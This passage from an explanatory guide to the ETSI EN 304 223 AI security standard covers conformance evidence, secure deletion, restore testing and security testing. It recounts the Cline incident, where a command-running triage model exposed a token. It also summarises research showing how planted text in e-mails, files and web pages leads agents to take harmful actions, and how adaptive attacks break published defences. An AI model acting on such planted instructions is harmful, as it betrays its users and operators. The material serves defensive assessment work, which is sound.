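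A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token (a password for programs) and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed a harmless extra program on users' computers. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

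Cline was not required to follow EN 304 223, which ETSI had adopted 13 days before the workflow started. The table compares what happened with the standard's provisions.

| Provision | What happened | What compliance would probably have done |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6, only necessary permissions, with a risk assessment | The model could run commands, although its job was to sort reports | Prevented the incident |
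| 5.2.2-4, policy on reporting vulnerabilities | Khan's report went unaddressed for 39 days | Prevented it if staff had acted on the report within days; nothing if the policy had existed only on the website |
| 5.2.2-5, tested incident and recovery plans | Staff left the exposed token active | Prevented the unauthorised release if the plan had included trying the old token |
| 5.4.1-1.1, other measures where no update is available | Cline withdrew the workflow, but only after Khan had gone public | Limited the period of exposure |
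| 5.2.1-3.1, known good state (recommended) | A corrected version was available after about eight hours | Limited the harm |
| 5.3.1-2.2 and 5.3.1-3 (recommended), informing and helping users | Cline told users how to check their version and remove the extra program | Limited the harm |
| 5.4.2-1, logs | Cline traced the releases made since 21 December to authorised work, apart from the one on 17 February | Only recorded the incident |

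Whether Cline complied with 5.1.2-6 depends on how carefully it had assessed the risks. The workflow had few listed permissions. It could read Cline's code but not change it, and an assessor who looked only at that list might have approved it. The danger came from its permission to run commands and its indirect link to the process that publishes releases. Rizwan concludes that giving a model such access while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user the same access. Cline plans to limit any future automation of this kind to reading, with no ability to run commands.

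The mistake with the token is a good reason to test plans. Staff checked their work, but relied on a management page that showed no active tokens and did not list the exposed one. Cline now requires staff to check the credential itself and is setting deadlines for responding to reports. EN 304 223 contains no such deadline, although ETSI suggests promising a reply within 48 hours. A reply by 3 January could have ended the exposure five weeks earlier.

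Cline needed its logs to tell its users which versions were safe, though the logs could not have stopped anything. It had to check a period of 58 days, and with only 30 days of records it could not have checked the first four weeks.

Rizwan describes the effect on users as low, and the company has an interest in saying so. The harm was small mainly because the intruder chose to install a harmless program. A malicious one could have done much more harm in eight hours.

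### Retiring a system

Both provisions of Principle 13 require Developers and System Operators to involve Data Custodians. ETSI suggests that the custodians approve each deletion or transfer before it happens.

Provision 5.5.1-1 requires an organisation that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data to "securely dispose of these assets". This makes sense if the fraud company sells its model and deletes its own copies, but little sense if it shares ownership with a partner and both continue to use the model. A reasonable reading is that each party deletes whatever it no longer has a right to keep. The stated purpose is to stop security problems from passing from one system to another, so the seller should also hand over the training records and a list of known weaknesses. Otherwise the buyer could inherit a poisoned model without knowing it.

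When an organisation shuts a system down, Provision 5.5.1-2 requires it to securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The provision doesn't mention the model itself, but in ETSI's example the fraud-detection company also deletes the model's weights.

Deleting a file normally often leaves its contents on the disk until something else overwrites them. Secure deletion means overwriting the data, destroying the disk or, if the data is encrypted, destroying every copy of the encryption key. The hospital would have to securely delete its prompts, logs, test data and backups, and any copies that its supplier holds. It should also close the chatbot's accounts and cancel its access keys, since someone can still use a forgotten key to get into the booking system.

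In ETSI's example, the chatbot's owner deletes all conversation logs on retirement. If a patient complained two months later about the chatbot's advice, the hospital would have no record of that advice. The word "applicable" leaves room for the better solution of keeping the logs until their normal retention period ends and then deleting them.

### What a model keeps after deletion

If a bank customer asks for her data to be deleted and the fraud company removes her 300 payments from its training set, the models it has already trained do not change. During training, each payment slightly adjusted many of the models' weights, and those adjustments remain. The company cannot simply subtract them, because the effect of each payment also depended on all the training that came before it.

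The reliable remedy is to train a new model without the payments, starting from a version that never contained them, and to delete the affected versions and any that the company built on them. Researchers are also developing methods, called machine unlearning, to make a model forget particular records without complete retraining. A company that used such a method would have to show that it had worked. It could try membership inference, the attack that reveals whether a record was in the training set. A successful attack would mean that the model still held some information about the payments, but a failed attack would not prove that it held none.

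An annex to ETSI's guide mentions that a system containing personal data may need to allow partial deletion and an update of the model when a person requests it. EN 304 223 has no such provision, so a company could delete a dataset, keep the model it trained on that data and still conform.

The hospital's leaflets are easier to remove because the chatbot looks them up and the model isn't trained on them. Once the hospital deletes a leaflet, its search index entry and its backups, the chatbot can no longer quote it.

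The fraud company has a harder task because two banks run the model on their own computers. It cannot delete those copies itself, so the contract has to require the banks to delete them and confirm in writing that they have done so. The company should also give each bank the hashes of the versions to delete, since one bank has already renamed its file.

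## Which records show that a requirement is met?

Even if a bank gives the fraud detection company a signed statement that it has deleted an old version of the detector, the file may still be on one of the bank's servers. For more certainty, an assessor could read the bank's deletion record, talk to the employee who did the work, or search the servers for a file with the same hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these methods "examine", "interview" and "test" in its guide SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*.

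### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST uses "examine" to mean reviewing, inspecting or observing a document, mechanism or activity. An interview is a discussion with individuals or groups in the organisation. In a test, the assessor exercises a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compares the result with the expected one. NIST wrote the guide to accompany its catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, but the three methods work for any control. Organisations can tailor the procedures to their risk tolerance and use them for self-assessments or assessments by outsiders (NIST, 2021).

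Each method can miss problems that another would catch. Suppose the hospital's incident plan, which provision 5.2.2-5 requires, makes a night receptionist responsible for switching off the chatbot during an attack. An assessor who examines the plan finds a name, a telephone number and a recent signature, but that receptionist may have left in March. An interview with the current receptionist would reveal this. However, a receptionist trained last week can describe the procedure perfectly without knowing that the switch only hides the chat window on the website and that the chatbot still works in the hospital's phone app. A test would reveal this if the assessor thought to try the app.

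Tests also have limits. A rehearsal on one night covers only one receptionist, who may have known that the assessor was coming. Some provisions can't be tested at all. For example, only documents and the people involved can show whether management weighed the security risks before deciding to build the chatbot (5.1.2-1).

The assessor must also decide how thoroughly to examine things and how many to examine, which NIST calls depth and coverage. For basic coverage, NIST asks for a representative sample, by type and by number within each type. If the hospital has 40 receptionists and six of them work nights, the assessor should speak to some who work nights and some who don't.

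### From intention to effect

Some records prove more than others. The table shows four records of one control, the hospital's rule that a program must delete full conversations after 30 days.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on deletion, approved on 12 January | The hospital intends to delete conversations after 30 days | Whether anyone set up the program |
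| Export of the program's settings, made on 4 May | The limit was 30 days on 4 May | Whether it was the same in April, and whether the program runs |
| The program's log from 1 February to 4 May | The program ran on all 93 nights and deleted conversations each time | Whether it reaches every copy |
| Witnessed test: the assessor types an invented phrase into the chatbot on 4 May and searches for it on 5 June | The phrase has gone from every place the assessor searched | Whether there is a copy somewhere else |

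Suppose that on 5 June the assessor finds nothing in the main log but finds the phrase in a weekly backup, which the hospital keeps for six months. The first three records were accurate, but none would have led the assessor to the backup.

The order in the table is a rule of thumb, because the best record depends on the wording of the provision. Under 5.2.2-4, for example, organisations must publish and implement a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. The policy on the website is direct proof that they published it, but to check that they implemented it, the assessor needs the dates on which reports arrived and staff replied. To show that staff reviewed the logs every week for a year, 52 dated review notes are better evidence than a single review that the assessor watches.

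### The status of TS 104 216

ETSI suggests that readers can use its implementation guide to define test scenarios and develop a test plan, but it leaves the assessment method to TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI". That specification was still in development in January 2026, according to wired-gov, and a search in early December still found no published version online, although it could have missed a very recent one. The introduction to EN 304 223 nevertheless describes the specification as if it were already available, stating that it "provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems".

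Assessors therefore have to choose their own methods for now, and a customer who wants comparable results from two suppliers should name the method in each contract. Even if TS 104 216 were published, it would bind only those who agree to use it, because EN 304 223 lists it as not needed for conformance.

### How ETSI tests consumer devices

ETSI had the same gap with EN 303 645, its standard for internet-connected consumer devices. It released the standard in June 2020. The test specification, TS 103 701, is dated August 2021, and ETSI (2021) announced it that October. The same 14-month interval would put TS 104 216 in February 2027, but ETSI is not committed to that date.

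In TS 103 701, the supplier is the company that submits a device, and the test laboratory is whoever assesses it. The laboratory can be an independent firm, a customer or a department of the supplier. It operates the device through the device's normal interfaces and knows part of the design from the supplier's description. The table shows the six phases and how they might work for the property-valuation company, which provision 5.2.2-2 of EN 304 223 requires to protect its API against attacks.

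| Phase in TS 103 701 | The same phase for the valuation company |
|---|---|
| 1. The supplier identifies the device | The company gives the name of the product and the versions of the model and the API |
| 2. The supplier declares "Yes", "No" or "N/A" (not applicable) for each provision | It declares "Yes" for 5.2.2-2 |
| 3. The supplier gives details for testing for each "Yes" | It describes the limit of 100 valuations per customer per day, how it recognises accounts that belong together, and the addresses at which the API accepts requests |
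| 4. The laboratory verifies the declaration | The assessor looks for any "No" beside a "shall" and any doubtful "N/A" |
| 5. The laboratory tests design and function | Design: would the limit, as described, keep a customer below 40,000 valuations a year? Function: does the API refuse the 101st request, even from a second account? |
| 6. The laboratory gives an overall verdict | The assessor decides between pass, fail and inconclusive |

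ETSI separates design tests from functional tests because a sound design can be badly built, and a device with a weak design can still behave well in a test. In the design test for passwords, the laboratory checks whether the method the supplier describes gives every device its own password. In the functional test, it also looks for login methods missing from the supplier's description, for example by scanning the network.

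That search would be just as useful for AI systems. Suppose the assessor scans the valuation company's servers and finds an API address from 2023 that has no daily limit and that a few estate agents still use. The company described the new address accurately and passed the design test, but it still fails 5.2.2-2 because a rival could use the old address to copy the model.

The laboratory fails a device if the device fails any provision that the supplier claims to meet. If missing information or tools prevent the laboratory from carrying out a test properly, the verdict is "inconclusive". This distinction is useful for AI systems, whose owners may have good controls but poor records. If a hospital deleted the logs of its restore test, nobody has shown whether the restore works.

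Two features of the method would be risky to copy. First, if a device fails only on a recommendation, the supplier can withdraw its claim to meet that recommendation, give a justification and receive an overall pass from the same results. ETSI points out that publishing the declaration beside the verdict would let readers see which recommendations the supplier claimed. Second, the laboratory only has to check that a justification exists for each recommendation the supplier skipped. ETSI defines a "check" as a simple comparison that needs no expertise, so "too expensive" would be accepted as a justification. Analysing logs is only a recommendation in EN 304 223, so an assessor using that standard should judge the supplier's reasons.

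Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) considered EN 303 645 and TS 103 701 too generic for an assessment without additions, which it supplies in *Amendments for Conformance Assessments based on ETSI EN 303 645/TS 103 701*. BSI's *Consumer IoT* page has templates that manufacturers can fill in for the declaration, the testing details and the results. TS 104 216 will probably need similar additions, because EN 304 223 covers systems as different as a shop's chatbot and a bank's fraud detector.

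A laboratory can test the same smart lock all day, but the hospital's chatbot relies on a model on somebody else's computers, and its answers vary, which makes test results harder to interpret. For parts that the laboratory can't test itself, ETSI's rules on evidence from outside the assessment would help. Under TS 103 701, the laboratory may accept an existing certificate or test report if its scope fits, its tests serve the same purpose, and they went deep enough. An audit report that covers only the supplier's offices and payroll system doesn't show the hospital how the supplier protects the model's weights.

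### Provisions that do not apply

The answer "not applicable" removes a provision from the assessment, so an organisation can easily misuse it. Under TS 103 701, a supplier may give this answer only for a conditional provision and must explain why. The laboratory then looks for signs that the condition holds after all. In ETSI's example, a supplier marks a provision on updates as not applicable, saying the device has no update mechanism. If the laboratory finds any such mechanism, the answer was wrong. A supplier that could fulfil a provision but does not must answer "No" and give a reason.

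The same rules suit the conditional requirements in EN 304 223. Suppose that only the valuation company's own staff used its model. A weak entry for provision 5.2.2-2 would be "N/A, internal tool". A better one would quote the condition, that the Developer offers an API to external customers or collaborators, and state that only the company's 35 valuers can reach the API, through the office network. It would cite an export of the network rules and a list of accounts. It would also give the date, name the person who decided, and state that the company will reconsider as soon as anyone outside gets access.

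The assessor can compare the accounts with the staff list and try to reach the API from a phone outside the office. If one account belongs to a university that uses the model for research without paying, an entry that lists no customers or collaborators is wrong, because the university is a collaborator.

High cost, small size or a lack of past attacks does not make a provision inapplicable, and neither does someone else having the duty to meet it. The hospital did not train its chatbot's model, so it does not have to document the sources of the training data (5.2.4-2). The entry should name the supplier and give the evidence the hospital has received from it, so that readers can see that the supplier still has this duty.

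ETSI's guide suggests that operators plan for attackers who take over an AI system to spread misinformation, but marks this measure as not applicable to predictive models such as the fraud detector. The measure falls under provision 5.2.1-3.1, on restoring a known good state. The company could not exclude the whole provision, because its only other measure, keeping backups, does apply to the fraud detector.

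### Evidence for twelve provisions

If a provision applies, the assessor needs a record and a way to check it against the system. The table lists suggested records and checks for provisions from all five phases of EN 304 223.

| Phase | Provision | Good evidence | How an assessor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5.1.1-1.1, training that fits each role | Dated course material for each role, with attendance lists | Ask two developers to describe an attack on their own system |
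| Design | 5.1.2-1, assessment before creating a system | Signed assessment with the problem, the risks and the ways to reduce them | Compare its date with the first entry in the version history of the code |
| Design | 5.1.3-1, analysis of threats | Threat model with its earlier versions, and a control or signed acceptance beside each threat | Pick a connection from the inventory and look for it in the threat model |
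| Design | 5.1.4-3, human oversight as a control | Reviewers' monthly scores on cases with known answers | Watch a reviewer work through the queue |
| Development | 5.2.1-1, inventory | List of assets with versions, owners and connections | Pick ten components that are running and look for them in the list |
| Development | 5.2.2-3, separate environments | Export of permissions and network rules | Try to open the training data from a live server |
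| Development | 5.2.3-3, new evaluation of released models | Test script, all the results and the exact model version | Repeat part of the evaluation |
| Development | 5.2.4-1.2, hashes | Published hashes beside the version names | Download a file and calculate its hash |
| Deployment | 5.3.1-1, telling users about their data | Every version of the notice, with dates, and the supplier's contract | Read the notice as a user would and compare it with where the data is stored |
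| Maintenance | 5.4.1-1, security updates | Dates on which each update was ready, announced and installed | Look up the version on a live machine |
| Maintenance | 5.4.2-1, logs | Logs for the whole period, with an explanation of any gaps | Make an unusual request and find it in the log |
| End of life | 5.5.1-2, secure deletion | Data Custodian's approval, list of all copies and a deletion record for each | Try an old access key and search a backup for a deleted file |

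Many of the checks start with the system itself. If an assessor picks ten items from the inventory and finds them all on the servers, those ten items are real, but the inventory could still be missing half the system. To find the gaps, such as a physiotherapy department's chatbot that nobody reported to IT, the assessor has to pick components of the system and look for them in the inventory.

One check can provide evidence for several provisions, so TS 103 701 lets laboratories merge tests. For example, if an assessor sends the hospital's chatbot a message with hidden instructions to cancel another patient's appointment, the result helps show whether the chatbot meets the provisions on permissions (5.1.2-6) and resistance to attacks (5.1.2-2). The log entry helps show whether 5.4.2-1 is met.

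### Records an assessor can rely on

A genuine record may describe a different system from the one the customer uses. Suppose the fraud company sends a bank a security test report dated 28 April, before it released version 4.3 of its model. The report covers version 4.2, so the bank needs to know which version it is using. If the testers attacked only the company's API, the report also doesn't cover the two banks that run the model on their own computers. A good report gives the version, ideally with its hash, and lists what the testers did not test.

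A record's date matters because the system may have changed since the record was made. ETSI (2026) considers one-off audits insufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining, and has published a method for automated, ongoing assessment. Even without automation, an organisation can have each record expire on a set date or at an event, such as the release of the next model version.

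The assessor, not the organisation, should choose the samples. Suppose the fraud company changed its alarm threshold or other settings 500 times last year, and a bank wants to know whether a manager approved each change. The company could easily pick five changes that were properly approved. The assessor should check the full list of changes against the version history to make sure it is complete, then draw a random sample from it.

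If 50 of the 500 changes lacked approval, an assessor who checks a random sample of 25 has only about a 7% chance of missing all of them. If only ten lacked approval, that chance rises to about 60%. A sample of this size will probably reveal a common failure but can easily miss a rare one. An assessor worried about a dishonest employee should also check every change made at night or by someone outside the usual team.

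Someone could also alter a record before the assessor sees it. A log copied into a spreadsheet is easy to edit, so the assessor should watch the export or have read-only access to the original. The company can also hash each test report on the day it is finished and send the hash to the bank, so that the bank can detect later changes. A platform with ETSI's bill-of-materials service gives training records similar protection.

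Finally, each record needs a link to the requirement it supports. Without these links, an assessor who receives 300 files has to guess what each is for and will find it hard to notice a missing record. The valuation company could keep a table with one row per provision, like the shop's row on its chatbot's permissions, so that an empty cell shows what is missing. The row should also explain any step in the reasoning that isn't obvious, such as why limiting valuations per customer protects the model from being copied.

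### Restoring a known good state

Provision 5.2.1-3.1 recommends that System Operators ensure that "a known good state can be restored". Meeting it means that the organisation can identify the state ("known"), has reason to trust it ("good"), has kept all of its parts ("state"), and can bring it back into service ("restored").

The contents of a backup differ between systems. ETSI's example of a chatbot backup includes prompts, settings, documents, the access details for the model's API, and embeddings, which are the numerical form of the documents that the chatbot searches. The provider of a large model backs up the model's weights and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

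Suppose the fraud company has replaced its poisoned model with version 5.0. In September, it wants to show a bank that it could restore this version after an attack. The table compares three files of evidence.

| File | Contents | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A two-page policy that promises nightly backups and recovery "within a reasonable time" | The company intends to make backups |
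| Middling | The policy, the backup settings on 1 September, a log of 92 successful nightly backups since June, and a list of the files in the latest one | The company has copies, but may never have tried to use one |
| Strong | All of the above, the training records of version 5.0, acceptance criteria dated 3 September, and reports of two restore tests, one of which failed | The company can identify a state, has reasons to trust it, and has made it work again |

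The log of successful backups in the middling file shows only that a program copied some files. If an attacker had altered the model in July, the program would have copied the altered model every night since and logged a success each time. The file still looks thorough, and many assessors would probably accept it.

For the strong file, the company sets its criteria a week before the test. An engineer who did not build the detector must restore it on an empty machine within four hours. The restored detector must flag the same payments it flagged on release, out of the 2,000 past payments the company uses for its nightly check. The bank's assessor chooses the backup.

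On 10 September the engineer restores the model in under three hours, and its hash matches the one in the register. But the detector flags 610 of the 2,000 payments, compared with 412 on release. The backup did not include the threshold for raising an alarm, so the program used its default setting. The company adds the threshold to the nightly backup and repeats the test two days later with a new copy. The detector flags the same 412 payments as on release.

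The company should keep the report of the failed test because it shows that the test could detect a problem. The correction shows that someone acted on the result. Until 10 September, the company's records were middling and its backup would have produced hundreds of false alarms in an emergency.

To show that version 5.0 is "good", the company relies on the download log and training records as well as the test, because a restored copy of a poisoned model would also behave as it did on release. The log and records show that the company trained version 5.0 from the original downloaded model on a clean copy of the public data. The file should state that they go back only as far as the downloaded model.

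The company could also include its cloud provider's evidence of conformity with ETSI's platform specification. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), such platforms must support backup and recovery of stored data and of the settings needed to restore the system. That evidence would show that the company can make backups on the platform, but the company still has to switch them on and choose what to back up.

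The strong file takes a few days of work and supports only a recommendation. But provision 5.2.2-5 already requires the company to test its recovery plan, and if that plan includes restoring an earlier version, the same test provides evidence for both provisions.

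## What can security tests show about an AI system?

The fraud company could judge its restore test easily because it knew how the detector had classified each of the 2,000 payments on release. Security testers rarely have correct results to compare against, and they have to guess what an attacker might try. If an attack succeeds, the system has a weakness, but if it fails, the tester has learned only that this attempt did not work on this version.

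Principle 9 of EN 304 223 requires Developers to test what they release (provision 5.2.5-1) and System Operators to test a system before they deploy it, with the Developers' support (5.2.5-2). Neither provision specifies a kind of test or a number of attempts. In its implementation guide, ETSI suggests basing the scope of the tests on the threat model and giving each standard control its own test cases.

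### Kinds of test

The table shows five kinds of test as the hospital and the fraud company might carry them out.

| Test | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | The fraud company adds 1,800 false labels to a copy of its training data, trains a trial model on it and counts how many of the gang's payments the model lets through | Whether another pattern, or fewer labels in better places, would work |
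| Adversarial inputs | Testers take 500 payments known to be fraudulent, change their amounts, times and recipients, and count how many the detector misses | Whether criminals would change something else |
| Leakage of confidential data | The hospital puts an invented patient into a test copy of its data, and testers try to get the chatbot to reveal the details | Whether the supplier's model reveals its own training data |
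| Penetration test | Specialists attack the website, the accounts and the API around the model | How the model reacts to manipulative text, unless the contract includes it |
| Red teaming | Experts play the attacker and pursue a goal, such as cancelling another patient's appointment, by any route agreed beforehand | What a more patient or more skilled team would find |

ETSI's guide suggests widening a chatbot's annual penetration test to cover hidden instructions in uploaded PDF files. For the fraud detector, its testing examples focus on disguised payments and omit poisoning, although it rates both as high risks elsewhere. The fraud company therefore has to add the poisoning test, the first in the table, on its own.

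Two further ETSI reports cover testing methods. *Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers how to generate attacks, how to decide whether one has succeeded and when to stop testing, according to a summary by KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus. It covers only the machine-learning component, not its connections to other parts of the system. Those connections matter most for the hospital, because its model might obey a hidden instruction to cancel an appointment while the booking system blocks the cancellation. The other report, TR 103 910, includes risk-based testing, in which testers spend most effort where a failure would do most harm. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* also lists metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security among the report's contents. Both are technical reports, so they set no requirements that a system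 could fail. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, also has testing clauses.

### What a usable report records

Suppose the maker of the CV-screening assistant tells an employer that its product has an attack success rate of 0.5%, meaning that 0.5% of test attacks achieved their goal. This figure means little until the employer knows what the maker counted.

The result of a security test can change greatly depending on what is counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through text planted in e-mails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of all attempts but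 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts they submitted for judging. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

The employer could ask for a report with the entries below.

| Item | Entry for the CV assistant |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Assistant 2.3, with the exact model version, system prompt 9 and the text filter switched on |
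| Attacker's knowledge | Testers read the system prompt and the filter's design, and saw each rating but not the model's reasoning |
| Attacker's budget | Two testers for five days each, with an AI model to write variations |
| Attempts | 2,400, spread evenly over 60 CVs, with no text sent twice |
| How success was judged | The rating rises by at least two points out of ten compared with the same CV without the hidden text; a person checks every success and 100 of the failures |
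| Results | Successes per attempt and per CV, the date of each, and a list of what the testers did not try |

The first entry has to include the settings because the same model can be secure in one environment and weak in another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model used extended reasoning to operate a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

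The attacker's knowledge can change the result too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see inside the model, those who see its scores and answers, and those who see only its answers. It also reports an automated attack on MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if both runs request the same action. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker did.

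Security tests also need a reliable way to decide whether an attack succeeded. Testers often use another AI model for this, but Nasr and colleagues warn that it can be fooled in the same way as the model under test. They checked their own successful attacks by hand. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the harmful action had happened and a model to score the visible answer, with a pass mark that they had not tuned on their own data. Testers of the CV assistant can compare two ratings without a second model.

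Developers should pass their findings on to System Operators (5.2.5-3), and a specific finding helps more than an average. In ETSI's example, the developer of a fraud detector reports that it rejects fewer disguised payments when the money goes to a vendor the customer has used before. A bank could then review payments to familiar vendors more closely. An operator that rents its model can also read the supplier's reports. Anthropic, for instance, included prompt injection in its published tests of Opus 5. Those tests cover the supplier's model, so the operator still has to test its own prompts, documents and connections.

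### Three hundred failed attacks

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to manipulate the hospital's chatbot and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would fail with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Because a rate of 1% or more would rarely produce this result, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

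An attacker whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success can keep trying. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes.

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate that fits the result (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
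|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate could be much lower. But if the hospital wants to show that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, it needs about 6,000 test attempts with no successes. At two minutes each, those would take a tester 200 hours, so most of them would have to be automated.

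The hospital can also limit the number of tries an attacker gets. If it blocked an account after five suspicious messages, a success rate of 1% per message would give the attacker about a 5% chance per account. Blocking accounts does not help against text planted on a public health website that the chatbot reads, because the person who planted it needs no account.

The calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. Sending one message 300 times is closer to one test than to 300, and using a program to reword the same idea 300 times is little better. The calculation also assumes that an attacker's attempts are no better than the tester's.

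Results from competitions contradict that second assumption. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 30% of the time. But when the organisers ran a subset of the attacks, the success rate after ten queries was close to 100% for most models. Attackers also reuse attacks that work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first beaten, at least half worked again. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

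### Attackers who learn from failure

An adaptive attacker looks at why an attempt failed and changes the next one. Many published defences looked strong because their makers had tested them only against a fixed list of known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's safety rules. Most of the original publications had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used several automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants, choosing the method most likely to beat each defence. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. One defence, which trained a model to ignore planted instructions, had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test set, but an attack adapted to it succeeded in 96% of cases. In a selected set of scenarios that allowed a comparison, automated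 search succeeded in 69% and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

The attackers had plenty of computing power because the team was testing whether a defence could be broken and did not measure the effort required. A shop's chatbot may never face such an attacker. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests can also be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on a small open model. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of the defences that looked best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

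The newest evaluation shows that models have improved since then, but that the progress has limits. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 scenarios in which a model reads a planted text while working on a user's task. The text asks for an unrelated and usually harmless action, and an attack succeeds only if the model requests exactly that action with almost exactly the right details. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams shared notes and improved the text, with at most 320 attempts per scenario.

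Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 of the 100 scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66. The other six models each withstood all 320 attempts in one to ten scenarios. Three of those six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and each of the three did so in only one scenario.

The same experiment shows how misleading this arithmetic can be. When the agents ran on an older model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, they did not beat Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. That is 15,000 failures in a row, which by the rule of thumb puts the success rate below 0.02%. At that rate, an attacker with 320 tries per scenario would succeed in at most about six of the 100 scenarios. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 34. A tester using only the older model would have reported a nearly perfect result, and the estimate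 would have been correct for an attacker using that model.

Kurakin and colleagues, who work for Google DeepMind, switched off the protections that Google places around its models, so a finished product should resist attacks better. A model may also recognise a harmful request more readily than a harmless one. In a smaller comparison, they left the protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used 80 older scenarios. Their attack still succeeded in six scenarios within 25 attempts, while an earlier public tool succeeded in two.

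### "Withstand" and the risk that remains

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires AI systems to withstand attacks, yet 5.1.3-4 accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in them. There is a technical reason to expect this remaining risk. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the program's own command separately from the typed text. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* points out that language models do not separate instructions from other text in this way, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

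ETSI's wording suggests a workable reading, in which a system can withstand an attack that its model does not. Provision 5.1.2-2 applies to the whole system and includes failure among the things the system has to withstand. The guide justifies the provision on the grounds that organisations do not always prevent breaches and have to plan for compromise. On this reading, if planted text causes the hospital's model to request the cancellation of a stranger's appointment, and the booking system refuses and records the request, the whole system has withstood the attack.

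A lenient assessor could take this reading too far, since System Operators set their own risk tolerance and the person harmed is often somebody else. An employer may tolerate a few manipulated CVs, for example, but an honest applicant who loses an interview as a result had no say in that decision. An assessor should therefore consider who bears the remaining risk as well as how large it is.

A pass can then mean something fairly exact. The hospital's result could read: "In May, two testers who knew the design had ten days and 6,000 attempts, and did not change another patient's booking in version 1.4." More generally, Nasr and colleagues argue that the most an evaluation can show is that testers tried as hard as possible to break a defence and failed.

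### Setting the pass mark

A failed attack proves little by itself, so the acceptance criterion has to describe the attacker as well as the result. "Fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" is incomplete without what the attacker knows, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as success. The hospital could set a different criterion for each outcome, based on the harm it would cause.

| Unwanted outcome | What prevents it | Acceptance criterion | If the test fails |
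|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot cancels another patient's appointment | The booking system's permissions | No success at all, including requests sent directly from the chatbot's account | No release |
| The chatbot passes on planted health advice | The model and a filter | At most 2 of 60 planted texts get through, with 200 adaptive attempts for each; at least 95 of 100 ordinary questions still get a useful answer | The chatbot stops reading public websites and uses only the hospital's leaflets |
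| The chatbot reveals its system prompt | Nothing reliable | None, because the hospital puts no secrets in the prompt | The hospital records the risk as accepted |

The first criterion can be absolute because a program enforces the rule. The figure of two in the second row is a judgement, and the hospital should write down its reasons, for example that an attacker would first have to alter a page on a public health website and that every answer links to its source. The requirement about ordinary questions is needed because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass any attack test. Nasr and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in filters that look for planted instructions. The filters could catch the subtler attacks only by blocking many more harmless texts.

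The hospital should also decide in advance when testing ends, because a team that stops after its first 300 attacks fail and a team that continues until one works will report different attack success rates for the same chatbot. If the testers break the chatbot and the developers repair it, the testers need to test again with as many attempts as before. Repeating the attacks that worked is not enough, because the developers designed the repair around them.

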